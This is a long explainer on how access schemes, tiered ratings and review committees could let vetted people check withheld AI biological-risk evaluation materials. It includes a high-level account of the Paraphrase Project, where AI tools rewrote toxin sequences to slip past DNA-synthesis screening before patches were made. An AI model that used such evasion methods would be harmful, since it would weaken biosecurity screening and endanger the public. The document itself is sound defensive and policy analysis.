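# Vetted-reviewer and tiered access schemes for withheld AI biological risk materials

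## What AI biological risk studies withhold, and who wants to check it

Companies that build large AI models test whether the models could help someone cause harm with biology. They publish the results in model reports or system cards, which governments, journalists and other scientists rely on to judge how dangerous a model is. These reports are seldom complete, and often omit test questions, answers, records of what the model wrote and laboratory instructions, partly because some of this material could help an attacker. Biosecurity specialists call this risk an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

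When a study of AI biological risk withholds its materials, readers see a score but have little means of checking it. Vetted-reviewer and tiered access schemes are meant to fix this. In a vetted-reviewer scheme, someone checks who applicants are and why they want the material, then lets approved applicants inspect it under conditions. Tiered access sorts the material into levels by hazard, with stricter conditions at each higher level. Designing either scheme requires knowing what materials a study produces and what readers cannot judge without them.

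### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

A biological benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) use the word for closed questions that a computer grades. By their count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A typical item describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. Testing a model this way produces a record of test items, an answer key, scoring rules, the model's answers, and the prompts and settings that testers used to get its best performance, a step they call elicitation.

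In red-teaming, specialists pose as malicious users or probe the model in open conversation, then judge how useful its help would be. This produces prompts, transcripts and written judgments.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) defines an uplift study as one that measures how much access to an AI model changes human performance on a task, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Anthropic ran one in 2025, which the Future of Life Institute summarises in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute found no such trial at the six other developers it compared. The materials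 from a trial of this kind include the task instructions, the rubric, the experimental protocol, participants' plans or laboratory results, and their chat logs.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview combines three kinds of study: expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and a set of automated tests. Each is based on a threat model, a written account of who might attack, by what route, and which step an AI system would make easier.

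### What readers cannot check

Evaluators also withhold material for reasons other than hazard. AI developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question may end up in training data and no longer be a valid test. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological capabilities, withholds hazardous content and protected intellectual property. It also keeps a reserve of tasks that it shows to no one outside the organisation, and it does not give AI companies the solutions to its private tests. The table lists the usual reasons for withholding each kind of material.

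| Evaluation material | Why authors withhold it | What a reader then cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Some touch on hazardous techniques; published items can leak into training data | Whether the questions are sound and relevant |
| Answer keys | The right answer to a hazardous question is itself hazardous | Whether the "correct" answers are correct |
| Grading rubrics | A list of what makes a plan good is also advice on planning | Whether the grading was fair, and what a score means |
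| Prompts and settings | They may show how to draw harmful help from a model | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Model outputs and transcripts | They may contain usable advice, or participants' private data | How the model gained or lost its points |
| Task instructions and protocols | They may work as laboratory instructions | Whether the tasks resemble real misuse |
| Threat models | They may point to a promising route | Whether the conclusion follows from the tests |

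These gaps all matter in practice. For example, Ho and Berg note that the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used benchmark from SecureBio, are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. The answer key to such a test could plausibly contain an error, and only another specialist with access to the key would find it.

Grading matters most when a score is close to a threshold. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable and reports 0.802 on one of them. A slightly stricter reading of the rubric would put the model below the threshold. The way refusals are counted can also change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, against an expert baseline of 80%. The model lost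 many of its points by declining to answer, so OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a success. That score is 90%, which is above the expert baseline. Readers without the transcripts have to accept OpenAI's judgment of which answers were refusals and which were plain failures.

Transcripts can also expose a broken test. OpenAI had used a task in which the model picks the working protein out of five candidates without being told that only one works. Its staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from the name of a software variable, a flaw that an outsider with only the scores could not have spotted. OpenAI has since retired the test.

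Readers need to see a test's items to judge whether its tasks resemble real misuse. The best evidence for this is Ho and Berg's criticism of ProtocolQA, a public benchmark that asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. They point out that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure, which is the kind of argument nobody can make about a private test.

The last step, from results to conclusion, is hardest to follow when the evidence is human judgment. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR examined the public evidence for Anthropic's September 2026 finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise behind a novel biological or chemical weapon. In their reading, most of that finding depends on the model's failures of strategic judgment, ideation and guidance in red-teaming. Readers who cannot see the model's answers have to rely on someone else's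 opinion of which ones were failures.

### Epoch's complaint and the later reports

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. They concluded that the companies gave so little detail about evaluations other than the publicly described benchmarks that it was essentially impossible to know what they measured. Their main example was Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the performance of people with the internet alone, which it put at 25%. That makes the threshold 125%, but Anthropic had neither published the rubric nor stated the range of possible scores. A second threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, had no stated formula. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain divided by the assisted score, which is consistent with the first threshold, since a fivefold score gives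 (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

They accepted that information hazards explain some of the silence, but doubted that they explain all of it. Disclosing the range of a scoring scale or who did the red-teaming doesn't help an attacker. They also noted that a company that finds a dangerous capability may have to add safeguards that slow it down, so it has a reason to test lightly or report little. Readers were taking the results "on trust". They criticized the evidence, but did not think the companies were raising false alarms. They judged Anthropic largely justified in switching on stronger protections, because nobody could rule the danger out.

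In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) published a more systematic comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM reporting standard. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so companies could close many of the gaps by copying each other. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic's report described one private benchmark as 33 questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether it tested factual recall, reasoning or planning.

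The same comparison includes a case where a harmless detail, the question format, changed the finding. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question and reported 59% for both, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

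Reports from 2026 are better on several of these points. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI uses the harder format and gives the number of questions (322), the question writers' qualifications, and the scores of the 36 virologists who set the human baseline. Ho and Berg had found no clear threshold for any single test at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI now gives an indicative threshold for each biological test, and acknowledges that several were difficult to choose and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also states most of its thresholds, but refers readers to earlier cards for descriptions of several tests. Anthropic ran only automated tests on that model, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trial, on the ground that it did not exceed a model the company had already assessed.

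The 2025 complaint has therefore narrowed to the withheld material itself. Companies can fix a missing score range or baseline by publishing it, and some have. But OpenAI has never published the 60-question set on which GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ, and readers can't judge whether the questions are good from a description, however detailed.

### A trial with harmless tasks

Some studies avoid most of the problem by using harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76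 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the day. Participants worked with a virus that does not cause disease and a laboratory strain of bacteria, and the tasks were biologically unconnected so that the steps did not add up to a dangerous product.

Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a pooled analysis devised afterwards, the team estimated the likely benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

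A sceptical reader can check much of this. The team registered its design before participants began, registered its analysis plan before it knew who had been in which group, and published its code. An independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers at times fixed in advance, so outsiders can audit the assignment. The paper also discloses changes to the study, so readers can judge whether they biased the result. The team replaced its main statistical test when successes turned out to be rare, and cut the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of the original. It made both changes before it knew the group assignments.

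Openness made the study less realistic. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than its real counterpart. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. Not everything was public, since their availability statements list the registration documents and the code but not the participants' chat logs. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, including representatives of two of the funders, weighed the risks of publishing before it authorised the paper.

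People dispute how hazardous evaluation material is, and sceptics argue that attackers are held back by a lack of hands-on skill and laboratory access, which no document supplies. A vetted access scheme is worthwhile only if some real hazard remains after researchers have used harmless stand-ins and published what they safely can.

### Who wants to check, and what they need

Four kinds of people ask to see the withheld material, each with different needs. A researcher who wants to replicate the study needs the most: every item, the answer key, the rubric, the exact prompts and settings, and permission to run them. Even that may not be enough because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, a developer may have tested a private version of the model that nobody else can use.

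A journal referee only has to decide whether the methods are sound and the conclusion follows. The referee can often do this by reading the rubric, the analysis and a fair sample of items and answers, without running anything or keeping a copy.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, want to know how dangerous the model is. They need the threat model and the raw outputs. They may be able to compare these with information about real threats that outsiders don't have. Reed and colleagues report that several developers already share evaluation details with such institutes.

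An auditor checks the company's conduct, which requires more than a perfect copy of the published test. A company could report only the results from a model with its safeguards on, making the model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. To catch this, the auditor needs the unreported runs, internal records of how the company reached its decision, and access to staff who can explain them.

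Access to evaluation material is also different from access to the model, and a checker may have one without the other. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters and supplied a variant of the model without trained-in refusals. For the earlier GPT-5.5, SecureBio had eight days with filters off. SecureBio ran its own tests both times, which provides independent evidence about the model but leaves open whether the questions in OpenAI's private tests, which SecureBio cannot inspect, are any good. SecureBio also keeps its solutions from OpenAI.

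The phrase "tiered access" can blur the difference between access to a model's answers and access to the evidence about its safety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a class of prompts that a model should refuse from the general public but answer for verified researchers. A verified biologist can get more answers from the model but still cannot see the test items, rubrics or transcripts behind its developer's safety claims.

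## Deciding what must be checked and sorting the material into tiers

Before deciding who may see withheld material, the people running an access scheme have to sort it. They name the claim that a reviewer should verify, find the least material needed to verify it, rate how hazardous that material is, assign it to a tier with matching conditions, and set a date for reviewing the rating. Keeping to that order helps because someone who starts by rating a whole study will usually find something hazardous in it and then restrict all of it.

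### From the claim to the least material

In an invented example, a developer reports that its model answered 62% of a private 300-item benchmark correctly, below the 75% at which the developer would add safeguards. The claim that the evaluation is sound is too vague to check, but reviewers can split it into narrower claims. A specialist needs the items and the answer key, but not the transcripts, to judge whether the questions and answers are correct. Anyone can check the 62% from a list of 300 right-or-wrong marks, which the developer could publish because it contains no biology.

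The principle of least material is that a reviewer should see no more than is needed to check the claim. Data protection has long had a similar rule. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, apply it to secure platforms for pathogen data. By default, these platforms would hold only the variables a project needs, with summaries replacing raw genetic sequences where possible. Similar substitutions can be made in evaluation material. For example, a reviewer checking whether a developer counted refusals correctly can often use transcripts with the technical passages blanked out, because a refusal is usually recognisable without them.

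The principle works well when someone can state the claim in advance, but poorly when an auditor wants to know what a developer left out, because nobody can list the missing test runs beforehand.

### How many items the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the developer in the example lets a virologist inspect 60 of the 300 items, along with their answers. She picks the 60 at random herself and finds no flaws. She can then say with 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 300 items (4.3%) are flawed.

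This figure comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the odds when someone draws from a fixed pool without putting anything back. If K of the 300 items are flawed, the chance that a random 60 include none of them is

C(300 − K, 60) / C(300, 60)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction equals 240/300 × 239/299 × 238/298 and so on, with one factor for each flawed item. For 13 flawed items it comes to 5.1%, and for 14 it comes to 4.1%. So if 14 or more items were flawed, fewer than one draw in twenty would come out clean, and the virologist can rule those numbers out at the 95% level. She can't rule out 13.

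If she does find flawed items, she adds up the chances of finding that many or fewer, and the limit rises quickly.

| Flawed items among the 60 | Most flawed items among the 300, at 95% confidence | Chance of finding so few if one more item were flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 (4.3%) | 4.1% |
| 1 | 21 (7.0%) | 4.2% |
| 2 | 28 (9.3%) | 4.4% |

Whether 13 or 28 flawed items matter depends on the claim. Correcting an item can add at most one right answer to the model's score, so even 28 corrections would raise it only from 62% to 71.3%, and the developer's claim that the score is below 75% would still hold. The model would need 39 more right answers to reach 75%, and a random sample of 21 items with no flaws is enough to rule out 39 flaws. If the model had scored 74%, three more right answers would be enough, and the virologist would have to check 189 items without finding a flaw to rule that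 out. The claim therefore has to come first, because a reviewer may need to see 7% or 63% of the same benchmark's items, depending on how close the score is to the threshold.

The calculation assumes that every possible set of 60 items was equally likely to be drawn. If the developer picks the sample and knows which items are weak, it can choose 60 good ones from a benchmark whose other 240 are all flawed. A clean result then shows only that those 60 are sound. The same is true if the developer can repair items after the draw. To prevent both problems, the developer can first publish a cryptographic hash of the benchmark file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The reviewer can then draw the sample using a public source of random numbers, as the statistician in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did to assign participants to groups.

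The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every flaw she sees, and she may not in a field where experts disagree about the answers. If she misses one flaw in five, finding none in a sample of 60 supports an upper limit of 16 flawed items instead of 13.

### Rating the hazard

The scheme now needs a hazard rating for the material the reviewer has to see. The Meselson Center, the part of the research organisation RAND that works on biological threats, has devised a procedure for deciding whether to release its own hazardous findings. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper not yet peer reviewed, describes the procedure. The paper focuses on information that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to cause broad harm.

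While drafting a project proposal, the lead researcher fills in a ten-question form, which usually takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the work is likely to reveal a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one, or make an existing one worse. A researcher who answers "no" can skip the other hazard questions. Otherwise, the researcher describes the information, who might misuse it, how bad the harm could be, and how to reduce the risk. The form also covers the benefits of the work, including any that would be lost if the center withheld the results. Managers then decide whether the project goes ahead.

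Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team completes a longer form of 16 questions. Scoring then takes five steps:

1. The team gives scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of misuse and for its consequences. The likelihood scale uses probability ranges adapted from a US intelligence standard.
2. It averages the scores on each side.
3. It converts the two averages into "anchored" scores.
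4. It looks up the pair in a five-by-five grid, which gives a risk group.
5. It reads off the recommended action for that group.

Low-risk results need no restriction. For intermediate risk, the team publishes without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets. High-risk results go only to selected people who need to know, and the center does not do research that carries critical risk. In an example from Atanda and colleagues, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 rate as intermediate risk. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards.

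The managers make the final decision and treat the grid as one input. In hard cases they can convene an advisory panel of inside and outside experts.

For evaluation material, a vetted-reviewer scheme starts at the high-risk outcome, where results go to selected people. Atanda and colleagues don't say how to choose those people, but they report one of their experts' warning that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

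They also concede that the grid is weakest for unlikely but very severe events. Chances of 0.01% and 1% fall into the same likelihood band, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They recommend more careful judgment for these events, possibly with a direct calculation of expected harm. Much of the material from biological evaluations probably belongs in this part of the grid, so a developer that adopted the scoring unchanged would be using it where it is least reliable.

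Scores also depend on how much the scorers believe a document can help an attacker. Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which the group's deputy leader began in 2001 after reading Western biomedical publications. The group built a rudimentary laboratory with guidance from the open literature, but the plan failed. The case can therefore be used to argue either that publication is dangerous or that the danger is overstated.

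The legal definitions behind such ratings also change. The RAND definition matches the one in the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research, research that people could use for good or harm. A newer policy replaces the earlier federal frameworks and focuses more on the possible consequences of research than on a list of pathogens, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

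### Biosecurity Data Levels

Each tier sets the conditions of access for material with a given rating. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes one detailed model, a system of Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Bloomfield and colleagues set out the data types and controls in their longer paper on securing pathogen data.

The proposal concerns data for training biological AI models, many of which learn from genetic sequences or protein structures much as chatbots learn from text. It does not cover test questions, rubrics or transcripts. It also reflects less of a consensus than some coverage implied. The *Science* article has 12 authors, and the more than 100 researchers mentioned in news reports had endorsed an earlier, more general appeal.

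The authors sort data by what a model could learn from it. They have some evidence that the choice of training data affects a model's abilities. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. When some of the authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting their sequences.

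| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main technical controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
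| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a specific use | Secure research platforms, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Enhancements of such traits beyond known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance | Facial recognition, recording of where data came from |

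Each level adds controls to those of the level below. On a secure research platform, approved users run their code where the data is held, and only checked results leave. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers don't correspond. Bloomfield and colleagues call the tiers hypotheses that need testing. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements assigned to the higher tiers. If models can generalise that well from sequences, the tiers would need revision.

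The rules would apply only to newly created data. One practical reason is that nobody can recall data once it is on the open web (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

Some of this carries over to evaluation material. Keeping most material open and adding controls level by level also makes sense for a benchmark, as does classifying data before collecting it. A team that assigns tiers while still writing its questions can replace the most dangerous ones with harmless stand-ins. The proposal also includes a neutral body to enforce the rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, which would help applicants whom a developer has turned away.

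The tier definitions don't fit withheld evaluation materials well. All four restricted levels concern viruses, so a test question about a bacterium or a toxin would land in BDL-0 however hazardous its answer was. The tiers are also based on what a model could learn from a dataset, whereas an answer key or transcript can be useful to anyone who reads it. Jassi Pannu, who co-authored the definitions, said that off-the-shelf chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were not her concern, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), but most of the withheld evaluations test those systems. Download limits protect large datasets, but they do little when the hazard is a single paragraph that a reviewer can remember.

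The exemption for existing data makes sense for benchmark questions that are already public, but not for a developer's older transcripts, which may never have left the company and which the developer can therefore still restrict.

Other schemes sort different things. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS tiers requests for withheld research material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) tiers those tools by risk. The access levels AL1 to AL3 grade what an outside evaluator may access. Whichever scheme is used, the evaluation material itself still needs to be rated. For the 300-item benchmark, one sensible approach might be to publish the marks and scoring rules, show sampled items to identified specialists, and keep any answers with usable advice for supervised viewing.

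### How sorting goes wrong

The most common temptation is to classify too much. An official who releases something dangerous will be blamed for it, but few people will notice if the official withholds a harmless rubric. Developers have a further motive, because a high rating also hides weak questions and generous grading. A single hazardous item can also put an entire file in the top tier unless someone splits the file. The remedy is to rate each piece separately, record the reason, and have someone with no stake in the result re-rate a few pieces.

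Vague rules make over-classification easier. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policies that have scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, but their own tier definitions use the same phrase. They expect an expert board to replace it with objective rules that name virus families, data types and quantities. Until evaluation material has equivalent rules, two careful people could put the same transcript in different tiers.

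Clearing pieces one at a time is a mistake when the hazard lies in the combination. A rubric, a threat model and a list of materials may each be safe alone, but together they could come close to a plan. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity* describes a researcher named Holko's argument that a system can comply with the rules at every step and still produce an unsafe result. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing laboratory tasks that were not biologically connected. A scheme can rate the whole bundle as well as its parts and keep a record of what each reviewer has already seen.

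Random sampling creates a version of the same problem. If five reviewers each draw their own 60 items from the 300, together they will see about 200. Giving all five the same random 60 avoids this, as long as the developer fixed the benchmark before the draw and cannot edit it afterwards. But all five reviews then depend on one sample, which may happen to be unrepresentative.

Ratings also tend to stay unchanged. The BDL proposal calls for regular reassessment, and the RAND team repeats its forms at the end of a project, but neither gives an individual rating an expiry date. A date would be easy to add, along with events that trigger an earlier review. One such event is the appearance of the same information in a textbook, after which withholding it achieves little. Another is the retirement of a benchmark, after which its questions no longer have to be kept out of training data and only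 the hazard can justify secrecy.

Lowering a rating in time is hard during a disease outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies this proposal to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and studies of how it binds to human cells followed within weeks. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the laboratory data might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4, so an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

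Evaluation material is seldom that urgent, but it has deadlines too. A check on a model's test results is most useful around the time of the model's release, and a committee that takes three months to downgrade a rubric will be too late. However, publishing material by mistake can't be undone. When a review is uncertain, the committee can move the material down one tier so that more reviewers can see it, and still publish it later.

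## Releasing material on request through a journal, its authors or an intermediary

Once a team has sorted its material, someone has to store the restricted part and respond to requests for it. The authors can do this themselves or use an intermediary, a separate body that stores the files and decides who gets them. A journal can also show the files in confidence to a paper's peer reviewers. One well-documented case, which began with a DNA screening study called the Paraphrase Project, involved both a journal and an intermediary.

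### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order screen each request with software that mostly checks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could change a toxic protein's sequence enough to evade this software while keeping the protein's shape and perhaps its function. They tried this on one well-known toxin. Horvitz recounts in Microsoft's podcast about the project that thousands of the altered versions passed screening at two major suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. A White House biosecurity official called the result the field's first "zero day", a software industry term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

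Horvitz and Wittmann also responded as the software industry does, telling the people who could fix the flaw and keeping it from everyone else until a fix was in place. The 12 contributors named in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* came from eight organisations, including both suppliers, makers of screening software, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

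The team widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It generated more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four screening tools. Some tools flagged hardly any of the variants that looked most likely to work. The makers of three tools then patched them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the patches raised the average detection rate for the variants most likely to work to 97%. The team used computer predictions to decide which variants were likely to work, and did not make the proteins.

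Fixing the flaw took far less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann recalls that suppliers patched the first version of the flaw within a week or two, and that the team wrote its paper within a month. The team told the rest of the industry in about July 2024, through a consortium of more than 40 companies and organisations. But the team spent a year and a half or more deciding what to put in the paper and how to release the rest, and *Science* did not publish the study until October 2025.

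The delay came partly from contradictory advice. Some of the experts and officials the team consulted thought it should never share such information, while others argued that nobody could build defences without it. The team submitted a manuscript that left out the more sensitive details and explained why. The referees at *Science* asked for some of those details. The team then proposed that a committee review requests for the withheld material, and worked out the scheme with IBBIS.

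### How the IBBIS scheme works

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the applicant signs an agreement that is tailored to the material and includes non-disclosure terms, then receives the files.

The authors sorted the files into three tiers. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author of the paper, says they asked how much each file would help someone who could otherwise assemble the same open tools. The lowest tier holds the reworded sequences, the middle tier adds a record of which sequences the screening tools caught, and the top tier holds the complete code. This comparison also let the authors publish more. Alexanian says they put a lot of information that was missing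 from the preprint back into the *Science* paper.

An applicant who wants to check the 97% figure may not need all three tiers. As with the 300-item benchmark, a list of marks is enough to check the arithmetic if it also gives each variant's computed scores. Someone who doubts that the team correctly identified which variants were likely to work needs the sequences. A company with a new screening tool also needs the sequences and, to compare its tool with the others, the record of catches. The code matters mainly to someone who wants to repeat the whole study or extend it to other proteins.

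Alexanian says the committee starts from a presumption in favour of access. The authors modelled the process on the checks that DNA suppliers make on customers, and looked for reasons to rule people out instead of setting a high bar for letting them in. Applicants should usually succeed if they have a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Those the committee refuses get a list of reasons, which they can dispute by writing back to IBBIS. Microsoft and its partners describe no appeal to anyone outside IBBIS.

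The committee can declassify material when the risk subsides, and a trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can no longer run the programme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment of undisclosed size to pay for storage and administration in perpetuity, on the model of a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. An endowment gives the donor less leverage than a yearly grant because there is no renewal to withhold, but a fixed sum may not be enough if requests multiply.

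Declassification suits this material better than it would suit most AI evaluation material, because a list of the redesigned proteins loses much of its value to an attacker once every supplier runs software that catches them. No similar fix exists for a benchmark's answer key, so a team that copied the IBBIS scheme for a benchmark would need a different condition for release.

It is hard to tell how well the scheme works for people outside the original team. Microsoft's accounts date from October 2025, when the scheme was new, and do not give the number of requests or refusals. Alexanian called the scheme a pilot at the time, and hoped that many people would get access and that anyone who failed to get it would tell IBBIS why. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) returns to the subject, but all 12 of the original contributors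 are among its 13 authors, so it is not evidence that an outsider can get the files and use them.

Outsiders could make one of the most important criticisms of the study without any restricted files. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University who also works for a biotechnology company, pointed out that the authors had not considered whether anyone could actually make the proteins. Many of the variants might be impossible to produce in useful quantities. The authors had acknowledged this limitation. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, describes later laboratory tests, using harmless stand-ins, that three of the study's authors worked on with other scientists. Access to the withheld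 sequences would not have settled Krasnogor's point, because it takes an experiment to find out whether a protein works.

### When the authors decide alone

Most teams have no endowment and no partner like IBBIS, so they handle requests themselves, as with the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed without knowing who wrote them. SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous, and says the remaining methods are standard and in daily use. Access to the test is therefore less risky than access to a file containing the most dangerous material.

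SecureBio reportedly gives the questions on request to organisations with a record in biosecurity or AI safety, subject to export rules. Its announcement of the test includes an address for questions and comments, but no conditions of access. Checking an organisation's record is quick and keeps out most people with bad intentions, but it favours organisations that SecureBio already knows. A university virologist who has never worked on biosecurity might not qualify, even if they were the best person to check the answers.

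The answers deserve checking because SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. The models may share a mistake, or the key may be wrong. An outside virologist would have to find many wrong answers to overturn the conclusion that leading models outperform most experts on this test. Correcting five of the 322 answers would move a model's score by at most 1.6 percentage points. In SecureBio's results, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, a gap of about 20 questions. The experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

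*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), a newer benchmark, puts more of its access conditions in writing. It measures how much technical detail AI systems reveal when users make risky biomedical requests. The authors plan to publish summaries of the scenarios, the grading scale, the code and the overall results, but they hold back the full high-risk prompts and the most detailed model responses. Anyone who wants the withheld material must state a research purpose, an intended use, a plan for handling the data and an affiliation. Approved users should agree not to pass the material on, reproduce sensitive parts in public or use it to make AI systems more capable. The authors may also limit a user to the smallest subset that serves the stated purpose.

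Zhu and colleagues also grade each model response by severity, on a four-level scale that runs from refusal to a complete workflow. Responses at the two lowest levels can generally be published after routine screening, those at the third may need redaction, and those at the top stay restricted. The grades can be public even where the text is not, so anyone can recompute the results.

The weak point is how little the authors promise. They write that the restricted material "may be provided" where access is necessary for auditing, replication or defensive research, but they name no committee, set no deadline and do not commit to explaining refusals. If the authors choose the subset, an applicant also can't be sure it is representative. A random draw would solve that problem, as it does for the benchmark items in the earlier example.

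| | Paraphrase Project files | Virology Capabilities Test | BioDisclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Expert committee at IBBIS | SecureBio | The authors; no committee named |
| What an applicant must show | Identity, affiliation and intended use | Reportedly, a record in biosecurity or AI safety | Purpose, intended use, data plan and affiliation |
| Conditions of use | Tailored agreement with non-disclosure terms | Reportedly, compliance with export rules | No redistribution, sensitive publication or capability work |
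| After a refusal | Written reasons and a chance to reply | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated |
| If the holder stops | A successor organisation takes over | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated |

### Showing the material to referees

Unlike the holder of the files, a journal's editors have to decide whether a paper is sound enough to publish and whether publishing it would be dangerous. In a joint statement in 2003, editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, held that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work. They also agreed that journals need a way to review papers that raise security concerns, and that an editor who judges the likely harm greater than the benefit should have the paper changed or decline it. Journals with such biosecurity policies typically expect authors to flag these concerns when they submit, and editors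 may ask security specialists for advice.

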